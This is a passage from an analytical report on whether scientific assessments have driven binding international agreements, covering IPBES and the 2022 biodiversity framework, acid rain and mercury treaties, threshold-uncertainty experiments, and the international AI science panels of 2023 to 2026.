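The assessment also ranked the direct causes of damage to nature. Changes in the use of land and sea came first, followed by direct exploitation (such as fishing and logging), climate change, pollution and invasive species.

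### Tracing the findings into the targets

In December 2022 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the *Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework* (2022), with 23 targets for 2030. Its second paragraph says it "seeks to respond to" the Global Assessment, and quotes the assessment's figure of a million species facing extinction and its ranking of causes. Larigauderie (2021), then the head of IPBES, had written that the assessment was informing drafts of the framework. Global Issues' *Harnessing Science-Policy Collaboration* (2024), an article about the panel's supporters, goes further and calls the expertise in the panel's assessments "instrumental in shaping the targets".

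The order of events limits these claims, because the parties would have replaced their targets even without the Global Assessment. The existing targets were due to expire in 2020, so the parties had adopted the process for preparing a new framework in November 2018, six months before the assessment appeared.

The content of the targets is better evidence, though mixed. Targets 1, 5, 6, 7 and 8 cover, in order, land and sea use, exploitation of wild species, invasive species, pollution and climate change, the same five causes that IPBES ranked. But the Millennium Assessment had named those five in 2005, and the parties had set targets on all of them in 2010, before IPBES existed. IPBES added the ranking, which the numerical targets do not follow. Exploitation, the second most damaging cause, has no numerical target, while the target for invasive species, the fifth, is a 50 per cent cut.

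Seven of the 23 targets contain a percentage, a fraction or a sum of money:

| Target | Goal for the world by 2030 | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Restoration under way on at least 30 per cent of degraded ecosystems | Land and sea use |
| 3 | At least 30 per cent of land and 30 per cent of sea conserved | Land and sea use |
| 6 | At least 50 per cent fewer new invasive species arriving and spreading | Invasive species |
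| 7 | Loss of excess nutrients, and overall risk from pesticides and highly hazardous chemicals, each cut by at least half | Pollution |
| 16 | Food waste halved | Consumption |
| 18 | Harmful subsidies and other incentives cut by at least $500 billion a year | Economic causes |
| 19 | At least $200 billion a year raised for biodiversity | Finance |

The most famous number, the 30 per cent in Target 3, predates the IPBES Global Assessment, which supplied a strong reason to protect more of nature but not the percentage. Conservationists called for protecting 30 per cent of the sea at a world congress in 2016. In April 2019, a month before the assessment, a group of scientists proposed protecting 30 per cent of the land by 2030 as well. A coalition led by Costa Rica, France and Britain later campaigned for both.

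### Why no state has a limit

The convention's parties adopted the framework as a decision rather than a protocol. Carbon Brief's *COP15* reports that neither the framework nor the decisions adopted with it are legally binding. Even if the framework were a treaty, its wording would leave states free to choose their own contributions, because the targets are "global in nature" and each party contributes according to its own "circumstances, priorities and capabilities".

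Target 3 does not divide its 30 per cent goal among countries. If the world consisted of two countries of equal size, and one protected 45 per cent of its land while the other protected 5 per cent, the world would have protected 25 per cent and missed the target. No clause would establish that the second country had broken a rule.

The follow-up is equally mild. Parties "may" consider the results of global reviews when revising their plans, and the reviews must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". The Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *Landmark Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework to halt and reverse biodiversity loss* points out that revising these plans is voluntary, unlike updating climate targets under the Paris Agreement.

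The first global review took place in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026. Nearly 90 per cent of parties had set national targets, but fewer than half of the targets they had assessed were on track, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Secretary-General launches first global assessment of progress* (2026). Pledges to conserve land and sea fell well short of 30 per cent. Carbon Brief's *COP17* (2026) reports that developed countries had also missed an interim goal of providing $20 billion a year by 2025. The parties noted "with deep concern" that the world would miss the 2030 targets unless action sped up, and urged one another to do more. In response, they negotiated the Yerevan Pathway, which sets priorities for the remaining four years but no penalties.

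### Binding agreements made without IPBES

States have accepted specific duties on biodiversity, but none of the three main agreements since 1992 began with IPBES.

The Cartagena Protocol of 2000 covers living modified organisms, such as genetically engineered seeds. An importing country must give its informed consent before the first shipment of seeds for planting. The 1992 convention had required its parties to consider such a protocol. Many developing countries wanted one because they had no biosafety laws and feared that companies would sell or test modified crops there first. The United States, Canada, Argentina and other grain exporters resisted, and won a lighter procedure for crops meant for food, animal feed or processing. Scientists had reached no consensus that the crops were harmful. The protocol addresses this by allowing a country to refuse a shipment even when the evidence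 of risk is insufficient.

The Nagoya Protocol, adopted in October 2010, is about who profits from genetic resources. Under it, companies and researchers generally need the consent of the country that provides a plant or microbe, and must agree to share the benefits. Governments of species-rich countries had complained for years of "biopiracy", in which foreign firms patented products based on local plants and paid nothing. They secured the protocol as part of a package with new conservation targets and promises of money. Because the dispute was over ownership, an assessment of extinction rates would have had little bearing on it.

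The High Seas Treaty of 2023, in force since January 2026, covers the nearly two-thirds of the ocean outside any country's waters. It requires states to assess the environmental impact of potentially harmful activities there, and its parties can create protected areas by a three-quarters vote if consensus fails. The law of the sea had left these matters largely open. Developing countries wanted a share of the benefits from marine genes, the European Union wanted protected areas, and in 2011 they agreed to negotiate both together. The UN General Assembly decided in 2015 to develop a binding treaty, four years before the Global Assessment.

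Marine science did contribute to the High Seas Treaty, since biologists had to discover life around deep-sea vents before states could argue over the use of its genes. IPBES may also have helped indirectly near the end, through the target of protecting 30 per cent of the sea, which states adopted in December 2022. Coastal states control a little over a third of the ocean, so without the high seas they would have had to protect about four-fifths of their own waters to meet the target. This gave them a practical reason to finish the treaty, and its text was agreed in March 2023. However, the negotiations were already far advanced when the target was adopted, and the 30 per cent figure did not come from IPBES.

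All three agreements regulate something that officials can identify, such as a cargo of seed, a plant sample or a project at sea, and in each case a large group of states expected to gain control or money. Limits on habitat loss would restrict how countries farm, build and log on their own territory. That difference explains the pattern of binding rules better than the strength of the evidence does, because the evidence of habitat loss was stronger than the evidence against modified crops.

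### What IPBES has changed

IPBES has mainly informed governments. It gave the 2022 framework its diagnosis and some of its urgency, but neither a binding duty nor the framework's best-known number can be traced to it. Without IPBES, the parties would still have replaced their expiring targets, probably relying on the convention's own Global Biodiversity Outlook, which the framework cites next to the Global Assessment.

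There is equally little sign that IPBES substituted for binding rules. Governments adopted the Nagoya Protocol four months after agreeing in Busan to create the panel, and they finished the High Seas Treaty while the panel was operating. There were no serious negotiations on limits to habitat loss for the panel to displace.

Stott and colleagues similarly found that the science from IPBES was credible but that governments made too little use of it. Their evidence comes largely from people involved with IPBES, through 195 survey responses and discussions with more than 110 participants, so it is better at showing where the process frustrates its users than at measuring effects on policy. Some of those consulted described relations with the treaties as "asymmetric". The convention's advisory body considers IPBES reports on a set schedule, but the treaties have limited influence over what goes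 into them. Reports may arrive at the wrong time, or use concepts that treaty officials must translate into their own terms. The ozone panels avoid much of this because they work to the ozone treaty's timetable and answer its parties' questions.

The newest assessments are better suited to helping governments carry out decisions they have already made. In February 2026 IPBES launched a report on business and biodiversity, three years after governments agreed in Target 15 to have large companies disclose their effects on nature. IISD's *IPBES launches business and biodiversity assessment* reports support at the same session for a synthesis of existing reports to help countries implement and monitor the framework.

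IISD's *IPBES assessments seek to inform action to combat biodiversity loss* notes that a second global assessment is due in 2028, in time for negotiations on what follows the 2030 targets. This time the authors know which decision is coming. If they calculate, for instance, how much habitat each region can lose before extinctions accelerate, and governments then write those figures into national commitments, IPBES will have influenced the rules in a way that its first global assessment did not.

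## Comparisons across treaties, models and experiments

Ozone, climate and biodiversity differ in so many ways that their histories alone cannot show which difference mattered. Ozone had independent panels, few producers and promising substitutes, and any of these might explain why governments followed the scientists' advice. Researchers have tried to separate these causes by comparing more treaties and by building models and laboratory games in which they can change one factor at a time.

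*Preserving the epistemic authority of science in world politics* (Haas, 2018) cites counts of 140 global environmental assessments since 1977 and more than 32 international science panels. But the studies that look closely at how advice affects rules cover only a handful of cases each, so their findings depend heavily on case selection.

### Five regimes, and later a sixth

In 2000 Steinar Andresen and three colleagues published *Science and Politics in International Environmental Regimes*, which compared whaling, climate change, ozone, pollution of the North Sea and acid rain in Europe. They asked how far policymakers followed scientific advice, and whether the way governments organised their advisers made a difference. Andresen, Baral and colleagues (2018), in *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*, returned to the same regimes and added biodiversity:

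| Regime | Scientists' part in starting it | What governments did with the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Ozone | Raised the alarm in 1974 | Followed it |
| Climate | Studied the problem for decades before politicians took it up | Mostly accepted it, but did too little to reduce emissions |
| Biodiversity | Agreed that the losses were severe | Mostly did not follow it |
| Whaling | Warned of overhunting, but whaling nations ignored them | Banned commercial whaling in 1982, against the advice of their own scientific committee |
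| Acid rain | Swedish and Norwegian scientists alerted their governments | Followed it more closely over time |
| North Sea | Very little, since public anger over toxic dumping came first | Followed it more closely over time |

Andresen and colleagues explain most of this variation by whether a problem is "malign", meaning that it involves deep political conflict, or "benign". Their best evidence is the contrast between ozone and biodiversity. Scientists had long agreed about both, but governments acted on the advice only for ozone, where few companies made the harmful chemicals and substitutes were feasible. The design of the advisory body also mattered, but was seldom decisive. Science had the most influence on whether a problem reached the agenda, and less once governments began to bargain.

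Governments rejected scientific advice on whaling in both directions. Early in the twentieth century, they allowed more hunting than scientists thought safe because whaling was profitable. In 1982 they banned commercial hunting, although the scientific committee had recommended a more selective approach. By then most of them objected to whaling on principle, even at levels scientists considered safe. The North Sea regime also fits the science-first claim poorly, because states set it up in 1972 with almost no help from scientists.

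The choice of cases limits these conclusions. Andresen and colleagues picked regimes that showed the complexity of both global and regional politics, and all of them had a treaty. The sample therefore excluded problems such as deforestation, on which experts reported but states never agreed a convention. If 100 assessments lead to five treaties, a researcher who studies only those treaties will find that an assessment preceded each one, and may conclude that assessments are a reliable way to start a treaty, although 95 of them led to none. The study can help explain why some existing regimes follow advice more than others, but it cannot show how often advice produces a regime.

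It is also hard to judge whether a problem is benign without knowing the outcome. In 1987 chemical companies had not yet put the main CFC substitutes on the market, and few people would have called the ozone negotiations free of conflict. Andresen and colleagues also count scientific agreement among the reasons the ozone problem was benign. If agreement is part of the definition, the category cannot be used to show how much agreement mattered compared with cost.

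Comparisons also depend on the accuracy of each history. The main international ozone assessment began in 1984, before the discovery of the ozone hole, and the Montreal Protocol's own panels started work after states had signed the treaty. Andresen and colleagues instead write that the discovery led to expert panels, which led to the Protocol. With only six cases, getting the order of events wrong in one can change the overall pattern.

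### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

A larger research project asked why some assessments influence decisions and others do not. Its results appeared in *Global Environmental Assessments* (2006), edited by Ronald Mitchell, William Clark, David Cash and Nancy Dickson, the book whose definition of an assessment the UN's marine experts borrowed. In the opening chapter, Clark, Mitchell and Cash (2006), in *Evaluating the Influence of Global Environmental Assessments*, explain that the researchers began by expecting the content of reports, and the links between their authors and their users, to account for most of the difference. After a first round of case studies they changed their minds on two points. They decided that the process of making an assessment, including who took part and what they learned from one another, mattered more than the report. They also concluded that sound science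 was only one of three conditions for influence:

| Condition | What potential users must believe |
|---|---|
| Salience | The information bears on a decision they have to make |
| Credibility | The data, methods and conclusions are sound |
| Legitimacy | The process was fair and took account of their concerns |

All three are judgements that people make about an assessment, so governments can judge the same report differently. In one chapter of the book, Frank Biermann asks why assessments of climate and biodiversity had far less influence in India than in richer countries. Andresen and colleagues suggest a general reason. Rich countries tend to value scientists' independence, while many governments in the global South suspect that "autonomous" science means science by and for the North, and so want some political control over the result.

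Clark and colleagues think that an assessment must reach a minimum level on all three conditions to have influence, but that this does not guarantee it. The conditions can also conflict, as when a panel trades expertise for wider participation. Similarly, a panel that waits for better data may gain credibility but lose salience by reporting after the decision. *Information as Influence* (Clark, Mitchell and colleagues, 2002), an earlier paper from the project, argues that rules on who takes part, how the panel frames the question and how much it covers can help to balance the conditions.

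Some of the project's own case studies give more weight to politics than to assessment design. Stacy VanDeveer studied acid rain assessments in Central and Eastern Europe and linked their growing influence mainly to changes in the political setting, not in the assessments. Wendy Torrance examined both political context and content to explain why the 1985 meeting of climate scientists in Villach changed the debate when earlier assessments had not. Neither study suggests that a panel can gain an audience through good design alone.

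The editors included assessments with strong and weak influence, which avoids the mistake of studying only successes. They also included local cases, such as whether farmers in Zimbabwe used rainfall forecasts when planting. But they chose the cases to explore ideas rather than test them, as they acknowledge. They derived the three conditions from these cases, so the same cases cannot confirm them. Researchers can also easily reason backwards, deciding that a report lacked legitimacy because they already know that governments ignored it. A better test would be to ask officials to rate a panel before they make a decision, and then see what they do.

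The project's definition of influence matters most for the science-first claim. The researchers first looked for changes in policy and behaviour, but found this too narrow and added changes in people's goals, beliefs and agendas. The broader definition is reasonable for studying how ideas spread, but it allows an assessment to count as influential without bringing any rule closer. The book therefore offers little support for the claim that assessments produce binding regimes.

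### Acid rain: a round number, and then a model

Acid rain forms when sulphur dioxide and other gases, mostly from burning coal and oil, react with water in the air. It can kill fish in lakes hundreds of kilometres from the nearest power station. *Acid rain and air pollution* (Grennfelt, Engleryd and colleagues, 2019) traces the political history to October 1967, when the Swedish scientist Svante Odén described the problem in a newspaper article as "chemical warfare" among European nations. Sweden raised it at the OECD, where most delegates thought sulphur was a local nuisance that taller chimneys would solve. The Swedish delegate changed their minds by pointing out that radioactivity from Chinese nuclear tests had crossed continents.

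Eleven countries then took part in an OECD study of how far the pollution travelled. The study reported in 1977 that emissions from other countries measurably affected the air in every European country. Two years later, states signed the Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution, a framework convention. The order of events up to this point fits the science-first claim well.

The first sulphur limit fits this pattern less well. In the early 1980s German forests seemed to be dying, and newspapers across Europe ran pictures of bare trees. Grennfelt and colleagues call the alarms "often exaggerated", and researchers found it difficult to show that acid rain was the only cause. A group of willing countries formed a "club" to cut sulphur emissions by 30 per cent, a figure that was not based on any calculation of how much ecosystems could tolerate. It became the basis of a protocol signed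 in Helsinki in July 1985, which required every party to cut emissions by at least 30 per cent from 1980 levels by 1993, whether its sulphur fell on sensitive lakes or on soil that could neutralise the acid.

Britain refused to sign. Four days after states concluded the protocol, a minister told the House of Lords that it took no account of cuts made before 1980 (Hansard, 1985). The government aimed to cut emissions by 30 per cent from 1980 levels by the end of the 1990s, which it said would amount to a 47 per cent cut from the 1970 peak. By these figures, Britain had already cut its emissions by about 24 per cent before the protocol's starting date. The complaint therefore had some basis, though Britain also proposed to take several years longer than the protocol allowed. In the early negotiations, Britain had argued that the evidence was inconclusive and that no action was necessary.

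Economists disagree about whether the 1985 limit reduced sulphur emissions. Several early studies found that it led countries to cut emissions more than they would have anyway. Ringquist and Kostadinova (2005), in *Assessing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Agreements*, objected that countries choose whether to join. If five countries already plan to cut by 35 per cent and sign, while five others plan to cut by 10 per cent and do not, anyone who compares the two groups will credit the treaty with a difference of 25 percentage points, even if it changed nobody's plans. When they allowed for this, they found that the limit had no effect on emissions, and Isaksen (2018) lists two later studies with the same result.

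The second sulphur protocol was a different kind of agreement. In 1988 the convention's parties decided to base new negotiations on "critical loads", which are estimates of how much pollution an ecosystem can absorb without significant harm. Each country mapped its own critical loads, and scientists combined the maps with a model of how pollution moves between countries. Negotiators called the model's results "blame matrices". The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna, added the cost of reducing emissions in each country. Its computer model, RAINS, could then search for the cheapest set of cuts to achieve a chosen level of protection.

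In an invented example, a lake district can absorb 5 kilograms of sulphur per hectare each year but receives 15, so the excess is 10. Governments agree to remove 60 per cent of the excess, or 6 kilograms. Country A is responsible for 8 of the 15 kilograms and country B for 4, and the rest comes from elsewhere. Each kilogram removed costs A €10 million and B €30 million. If both halve their emissions, A removes 4 kilograms and B removes 2, at a total cost of €100 million. If A makes all the cuts, the lakes get the same protection for €60 million. But A's bill rises from €40 million to €60 million, and governments cannot use the model to decide whether A should pay it.

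A British minister told Parliament that the real proposal was also to close the gap by 60 per cent, with different cuts for each country according to the effect of its emissions (Hansard, 1993). States signed the protocol in Oslo in 1994. It set emission ceilings for individual countries, and its preamble refers to the critical loads approach (InforMEA). IIASA confirms that negotiators used RAINS. This is one of the strongest cases in which a scientific finding can be traced into a treaty.

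The Oslo protocol is a weaker case of acceleration. Finus and Tjotta (2003), in *The Oslo protocol on sulfur reduction*, compared the agreed cuts with an estimate of what each country would have done in its own interest without a treaty. They concluded that the protocol was no "great leap forward". Scientists may have strongly influenced how governments divided the cuts while adding little to the total.

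The 1985 protocol also created some of the demand for the later science. According to Jan Nilsson, the Swedish expert who led the work on critical loads, that work began when industry and negotiators asked for a sounder basis than a uniform percentage. Many scientists were sceptical until a series of workshops brought them together with officials. The rule and the research thus developed together, and the best modelling came after states had accepted their first limit. European emissions of sulphur dioxide have since fallen by 80 per cent or more from their peak. In Eastern Europe, however, the large reductions came only when industry collapsed around 1990, although several countries there had signed the first protocol.

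### Mercury: the same findings and a new government

Mercury is a simpler test of timing, because a treaty became possible without any great change in the science. Coal plants, small gold mines and other sources release mercury into the air, which carries it around the world. It builds up in fish and can damage the brains of children exposed before birth. UNEP published a global mercury assessment in December 2002, and two months later its governing council accepted that the evidence of serious worldwide harm was enough to justify international action.

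Governments could not agree on what kind of action to take on mercury. European countries wanted a binding treaty. The United States, under President George W. Bush, preferred voluntary partnerships, and China and India also opposed binding rules. In February 2009, a month after Barack Obama took office, the American delegation announced that it would support a treaty. The other main opponents dropped their objections within days, and the council agreed to open negotiations. Talks ran from 2010 to January 2013 and produced the Minamata Convention, which bans new mercury mines and phases out many products that contain mercury.

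The council accepted the evidence six years before it decided to negotiate. UNEP continued to publish research in that time, but the main conclusion stayed the same, so the change of government explains the timing better than new findings do. American policy had already started to shift by 2008, when Congress banned most mercury exports in a law that Obama had sponsored as a senator.

The assessment probably saved time later. By 2009 governments no longer had to argue about whether mercury was a global problem, and they finished the treaty text in under four years. The seismologists' work on detecting nuclear tests had a similar effect in the 1990s, because it was ready when governments finally decided to negotiate. Neither the assessment nor the seismologists' work led governments to start negotiating sooner.

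### Why a known threshold helps

Unlike case studies, models can show what would have happened if scientists had known more, at least for hypothetical countries. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes*, Barrett (2012) analysed a danger that strikes suddenly once total pollution passes a threshold. A treaty can easily keep countries below the threshold if they know where it is and the benefit of avoiding it far exceeds the cost. If they do not know where it is, cooperation typically collapses.

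*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which players in groups of ten bought chips that stood for cuts in emissions, though the players did not know that. Each player could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip earned each member of the group €0.05, no matter who bought it. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15.

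Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150, and the other nine players have bought 135 chips between them. The last player needs to buy 15, ten cheap and five expensive, for €6. Leaving out one expensive chip would save €1, but the total would be 149 and the player would lose €15, so the last chip is worth buying. The same is true for every player who expects the other nine to buy 135 chips between them.

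If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 100 and 200, each additional chip within that range raises the chance of avoiding disaster by 1 percentage point. That is worth 1 per cent of €15, or €0.15, to the buyer. Adding the direct benefit of €0.05, the buyer gains €0.20 from an expensive chip that costs €1. The ten players together gain €2, so the purchase benefits the group but leaves the buyer worse off. Ignoring the small direct benefit, a player gains from buying the chip only if that player's loss from disaster would be more than 100 times the chip's cost.

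The model gives an exact limit on how much uncertainty the players can tolerate. A selfish player will keep buying expensive chips only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than the loss divided by the net cost of a chip:

€15 ÷ (€1 − €0.05) = 15.8 chips

Barrett and Dannenberg had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg, in Germany, play the game once for real money, after some practice. Before buying, each player proposed a target for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding. There were four versions, with ten groups in each:

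| What players knew | Groups that avoided disaster | Average number of chips bought |
|---|---|---|
| The threshold (150) and the loss (€15) | 8 of 10 | 151 |
| The threshold, but only that the loss was €10 to €20 | 10 of 10 | 156 |
| The loss, but only that the threshold was 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 77 |
| Only the ranges for both | 0 of 10 | 80 |

Cooperation collapsed when players were uncertain about the threshold for disaster, but uncertainty about how bad the disaster would be made no significant difference. Players who did not know the threshold pledged slightly more than those who did (15.8 chips each compared with 14.7), but then bought only about half of what they had pledged. In each of the two groups that failed despite having full information, a single player had bought far fewer chips than promised.

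Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then checked whether behaviour really changed at a range of about 16 chips. They report results for 500 students:

| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98 per cent |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80 per cent |
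| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55 per cent |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46 per cent |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18 per cent |

The change occurred between ranges of 10 and 20, as the model predicted. The other six groups in the 145 to 155 version had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding disaster, while every group in the next version met with disaster. The results for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012 so closely that the two papers probably report the same groups, in which case they do not independently confirm each other.

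If the game is a fair guide, better knowledge of the threshold helps only when it is very precise. Narrowing the threshold's range from 100 units to 20 would remove four-fifths of the uncertainty, but no group in the experiment avoided disaster at 20. Estimating the damage more accurately would not help either if everyone already knew it would be severe. This is consistent with the history of the IPCC, which has become far surer that people cause warming without being able to say exactly where a dangerous threshold lies. But the US Senate's objections to the Kyoto Protocol can explain much of that history without any theory of thresholds.

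In real negotiations, countries can watch each other for years, and new findings arrive along the way. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, tried to reproduce this with 240 people at the University of Western Australia. Groups of six contributed money over ten rounds. Some knew that they needed to collect $120, and others knew only that the threshold was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the second set received a surprise warning that narrowed the range:

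| What players knew | Average chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|
| $120 throughout | 90 per cent |
| $0 to $240 throughout | 42 per cent |
| $0 to $240, then $84 to $156 | 38 per cent |
| $0 to $240, then $108 to $132 | 61 per cent |

The broad warning had no effect. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but its effect on the chance of avoiding disaster was not statistically significant, perhaps because there were only ten groups in each version. Most groups that received it aimed for the middle of the new range and stopped near $120. About $2 more per player would have brought them to $132, which guaranteed safety, but only two of the ten groups reached that amount.

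Cooperation under uncertainty held up better here than in the one-round game. Hurlstone and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment in which players facing an uncertain threshold cooperated more than players facing no threshold. A vague warning may be better than none, even if it falls well short of what is needed. Both teams conclude that negotiators should build penalties into the treaty, as the Montreal Protocol did with its trade limits, rather than rely on fear of a threshold.

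### Learning who wins and who loses

More knowledge can also make agreement harder. Suppose two states are considering a joint measure, such as a sea barrier, that costs each of them 4 and will bring a benefit of 12 to one of them. Nobody yet knows which state will benefit, and each has an even chance. Each therefore expects a benefit of 6 and a net gain of 2, so both sign.

If scientists identify the winner before the states sign, one state knows it will gain 8 and the other knows it will lose 4. The loser refuses to sign, and the measure fails even though its total benefit of 12 exceeds its total cost of 8. The winner can save the measure by paying the loser between 4 and 8. A payment of 6 leaves each state with a gain of 2, which is what both expected before the winner was identified.

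Partial knowledge need not undermine the agreement. If a study changes the odds of winning to 60:40, the less favoured state still expects a benefit of 4.8, which is more than its cost. At 70:30 it expects only 3.6 and drops out. The agreement survives without payments as long as each state has at least a one in three chance of winning, so research can continue for some time before it threatens the agreement.

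States that sign a treaty early, while they are still unsure who will benefit, may accept terms they would reject after a thorough assessment, a possibility the science-first claim does not allow for. This works only if states that turn out to lose cannot easily leave, and most treaties allow withdrawal. To last, an early agreement may therefore need a penalty for leaving or a fund that compensates the losers.

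Real negotiations show traces of this effect. The blame matrices for acid rain showed governments which neighbours were polluting them, which strengthened the case for common action but also revealed who would pay for others' clean air. In another example, governments cut income-group figures from an IPCC summary in 2014. Neither case shows that knowledge broke up an agreement. States signed two sulphur protocols with the matrices available, and in the second they used them to decide who should cut most.

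### What the models and games leave out

Unlike states, the players in these games were identical. In Magdeburg, each player had the same chips, faced the same prices and stood to lose the same €15. The United States and Tuvalu differ in what they emit, what they can afford and what they stand to lose. With unequal players, a known threshold could start an argument over who should do how much, which the Magdeburg players could avoid by contributing equal shares of 15 chips.

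The samples are small, with ten groups in each version, and most of the players were students deciding for themselves. Ministers answer to a parliament, voters and often companies that would bear the cost. The direction of any resulting bias is unclear, because ministers may be less generous than students, but they also meet the same colleagues year after year and can offer trade, money or military help in return.

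The model also wrongly predicted that nobody would contribute when the threshold was highly uncertain. Groups in fact bought about 77 chips. Many people bought all their cheap chips and none of the expensive ones, which closely resembles how governments adopt easy measures and put off costly ones. The exact dividing line of 15.8 depends on the prices and losses the experimenters chose. Hurlstone and colleagues warn that nobody can simply convert such a range into degrees of warming. It is an open question whether AI has a threshold that anyone could locate in advance.

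The games provide the least evidence about assessment itself. The players believed that the threshold was 150 because the experimenters told them, and they had no reason to suspect the experimenters of favouring any player. A scientific panel would first have to persuade governments that its number was right, and Japan's response to the Würzburg comparison of ozone models suggests that governments may distrust calculations made without their own experts.

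## The international scientific panels on AI, 2023 to 2026

Two international scientific efforts now assess AI: the International AI Safety Report, which about thirty governments back, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. Both draw on experts from many countries, which should make it harder for governments to dismiss their findings as foreign. Governments do not approve the text of either, and unlike the ozone panels, neither advises the parties to a treaty.

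### Proposals for an "IPCC for AI"

In October 2023 Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called in the Financial Times for an AI equivalent of the IPCC. They argued that lawmakers did not yet understand what AI was or where its main risks lay, and needed to before they regulated it. Later that month the Carnegie Endowment published a fuller plan for an International Panel on AI Safety. Under this plan, the panel would only carry out assessments and would not be tied to a proposed treaty.

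Two other proposals had appeared that July. Geoff Mulgan, Thomas Malone and colleagues, writing for the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, proposed a Global AI Observatory that would keep a database of incidents and a register of important AI systems, and publish an annual report. They described it as a first step that would create the conditions for successful regulation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Lewis Ho and colleagues, proposed a Commission on Frontier AI to build expert consensus on the most advanced systems. The commission was one of four possible institutions in the paper, and a separate organisation would set standards.

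Suleyman and Schmidt's article and the observatory proposal both put shared knowledge before rules, so they depend on the science-first claim. Ho and colleagues considered assessment useful in itself, and their proposed standard-setting body did not have to wait for it. Suleyman was running an AI company at the time, so he had a commercial interest in when regulation came, but that does not make his argument wrong.

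### The International AI Safety Report

In November 2023 the British government held a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, and the attending countries commissioned a report on the state of the science. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and winner of the Turing Award, chairs the report, and Britain's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat. An interim version came out in May 2024, and full editions followed in January 2025 and February 2026.

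More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated a representative to an advisory panel, but the independent experts had full discretion over the content (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Governments can therefore advise on the report but cannot veto its wording.

The 2026 edition describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments. Acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report leaves governments to judge which risk is worse.

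If AI changes faster than researchers can study it, scientific consensus may arrive too late to be useful. This is a problem for any version of the science-first claim in which rules must wait for consensus. In 1977, the US Congress dealt with the same problem over CFCs by deciding in advance how much evidence would justify regulation. Neither AI assessment can set such a threshold, because neither makes recommendations.

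### Bargaining over independence

In September 2024, UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Costa Rica and Spain then led negotiations on how both would work.

The main dispute was over how much control governments should have over the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, writes in an article for the Council on Foreign Relations that developing countries wanted governments to give the panel some administrative guidance and to have a larger part in nominating experts. He says rich countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Iran's delegation went furthest, insisting that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions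 Linger Over Inclusion and Impact*). Andresen and colleagues found the same division between North and South over scientific advice on the environment.

The drafts show how the compromise developed. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025), a summary by a civil society project, describes the opening version. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) covers the May text, which gave governments the most power, and CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) covers the one that took most of it away:

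| Draft, 2025 | Who would choose the experts | What governments would do together |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | The Secretary-General would appoint 20 experts, and the General Assembly would elect a 40-member advisory committee | Discuss AI once a year |
| 15 May | A committee, half of it nominated by states, would appoint 40 experts | Meet twice a year as a "Plenary on AI", and adopt a declaration |
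| 4 June | The Secretary-General would propose 40 names for the Assembly to appoint | Include a chapter on AI in a later review of the Compact |
| Later in June | The same, with no more than two experts of any nationality | Adopt a resolution on AI governance before the review |
| 17 July | The same, but with no more than two from any institution and no mention of nominations by states | Negotiate a declaration |
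| 26 August (final) | The same, with both limits and "due consideration" for states' nominations | Consult on "common understandings" |

The proposed plenary would have discussed the panel's work and given input, but the plenary was dropped from the text within three weeks. States did not regain a formal role in nominations until the final version.

Negotiators agreed more easily that technology companies should not influence the panel. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) had recommended an industry advisory council and up to three experts with industry ties in each working group. The final text has no such council, but it does not exclude company employees. The early June draft only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest. The next draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), required disclosure,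 and the final text kept that requirement.

Governments also wanted to limit the role of UN agencies. Oweke writes that these agencies compete for mandates and shrinking donations, and sometimes give governments self-serving advice. The negotiators therefore limited the UN to administrative support. According to Rahimi-Midani, the negotiators invited researchers, companies and campaigners to only two sessions in eight months, each lasting a couple of hours.

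### What the panel may and may not do

The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. It sets up a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The panel must publish a yearly report that reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and it may add short briefs on particular subjects. The co-chairs answer questions in the General Assembly up to twice a year.

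The panel must keep its reports "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" and cannot address military uses of AI. This excludes autonomous weapons, the application on which states may most need a shared account of the facts. The UN committee on atomic radiation, by contrast, was able to assess fallout from weapons tests.

The resolution also gives the panel no right to obtain information from companies. This is a serious limit because companies hold much of the evidence. In its preliminary report, the panel complains that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026).

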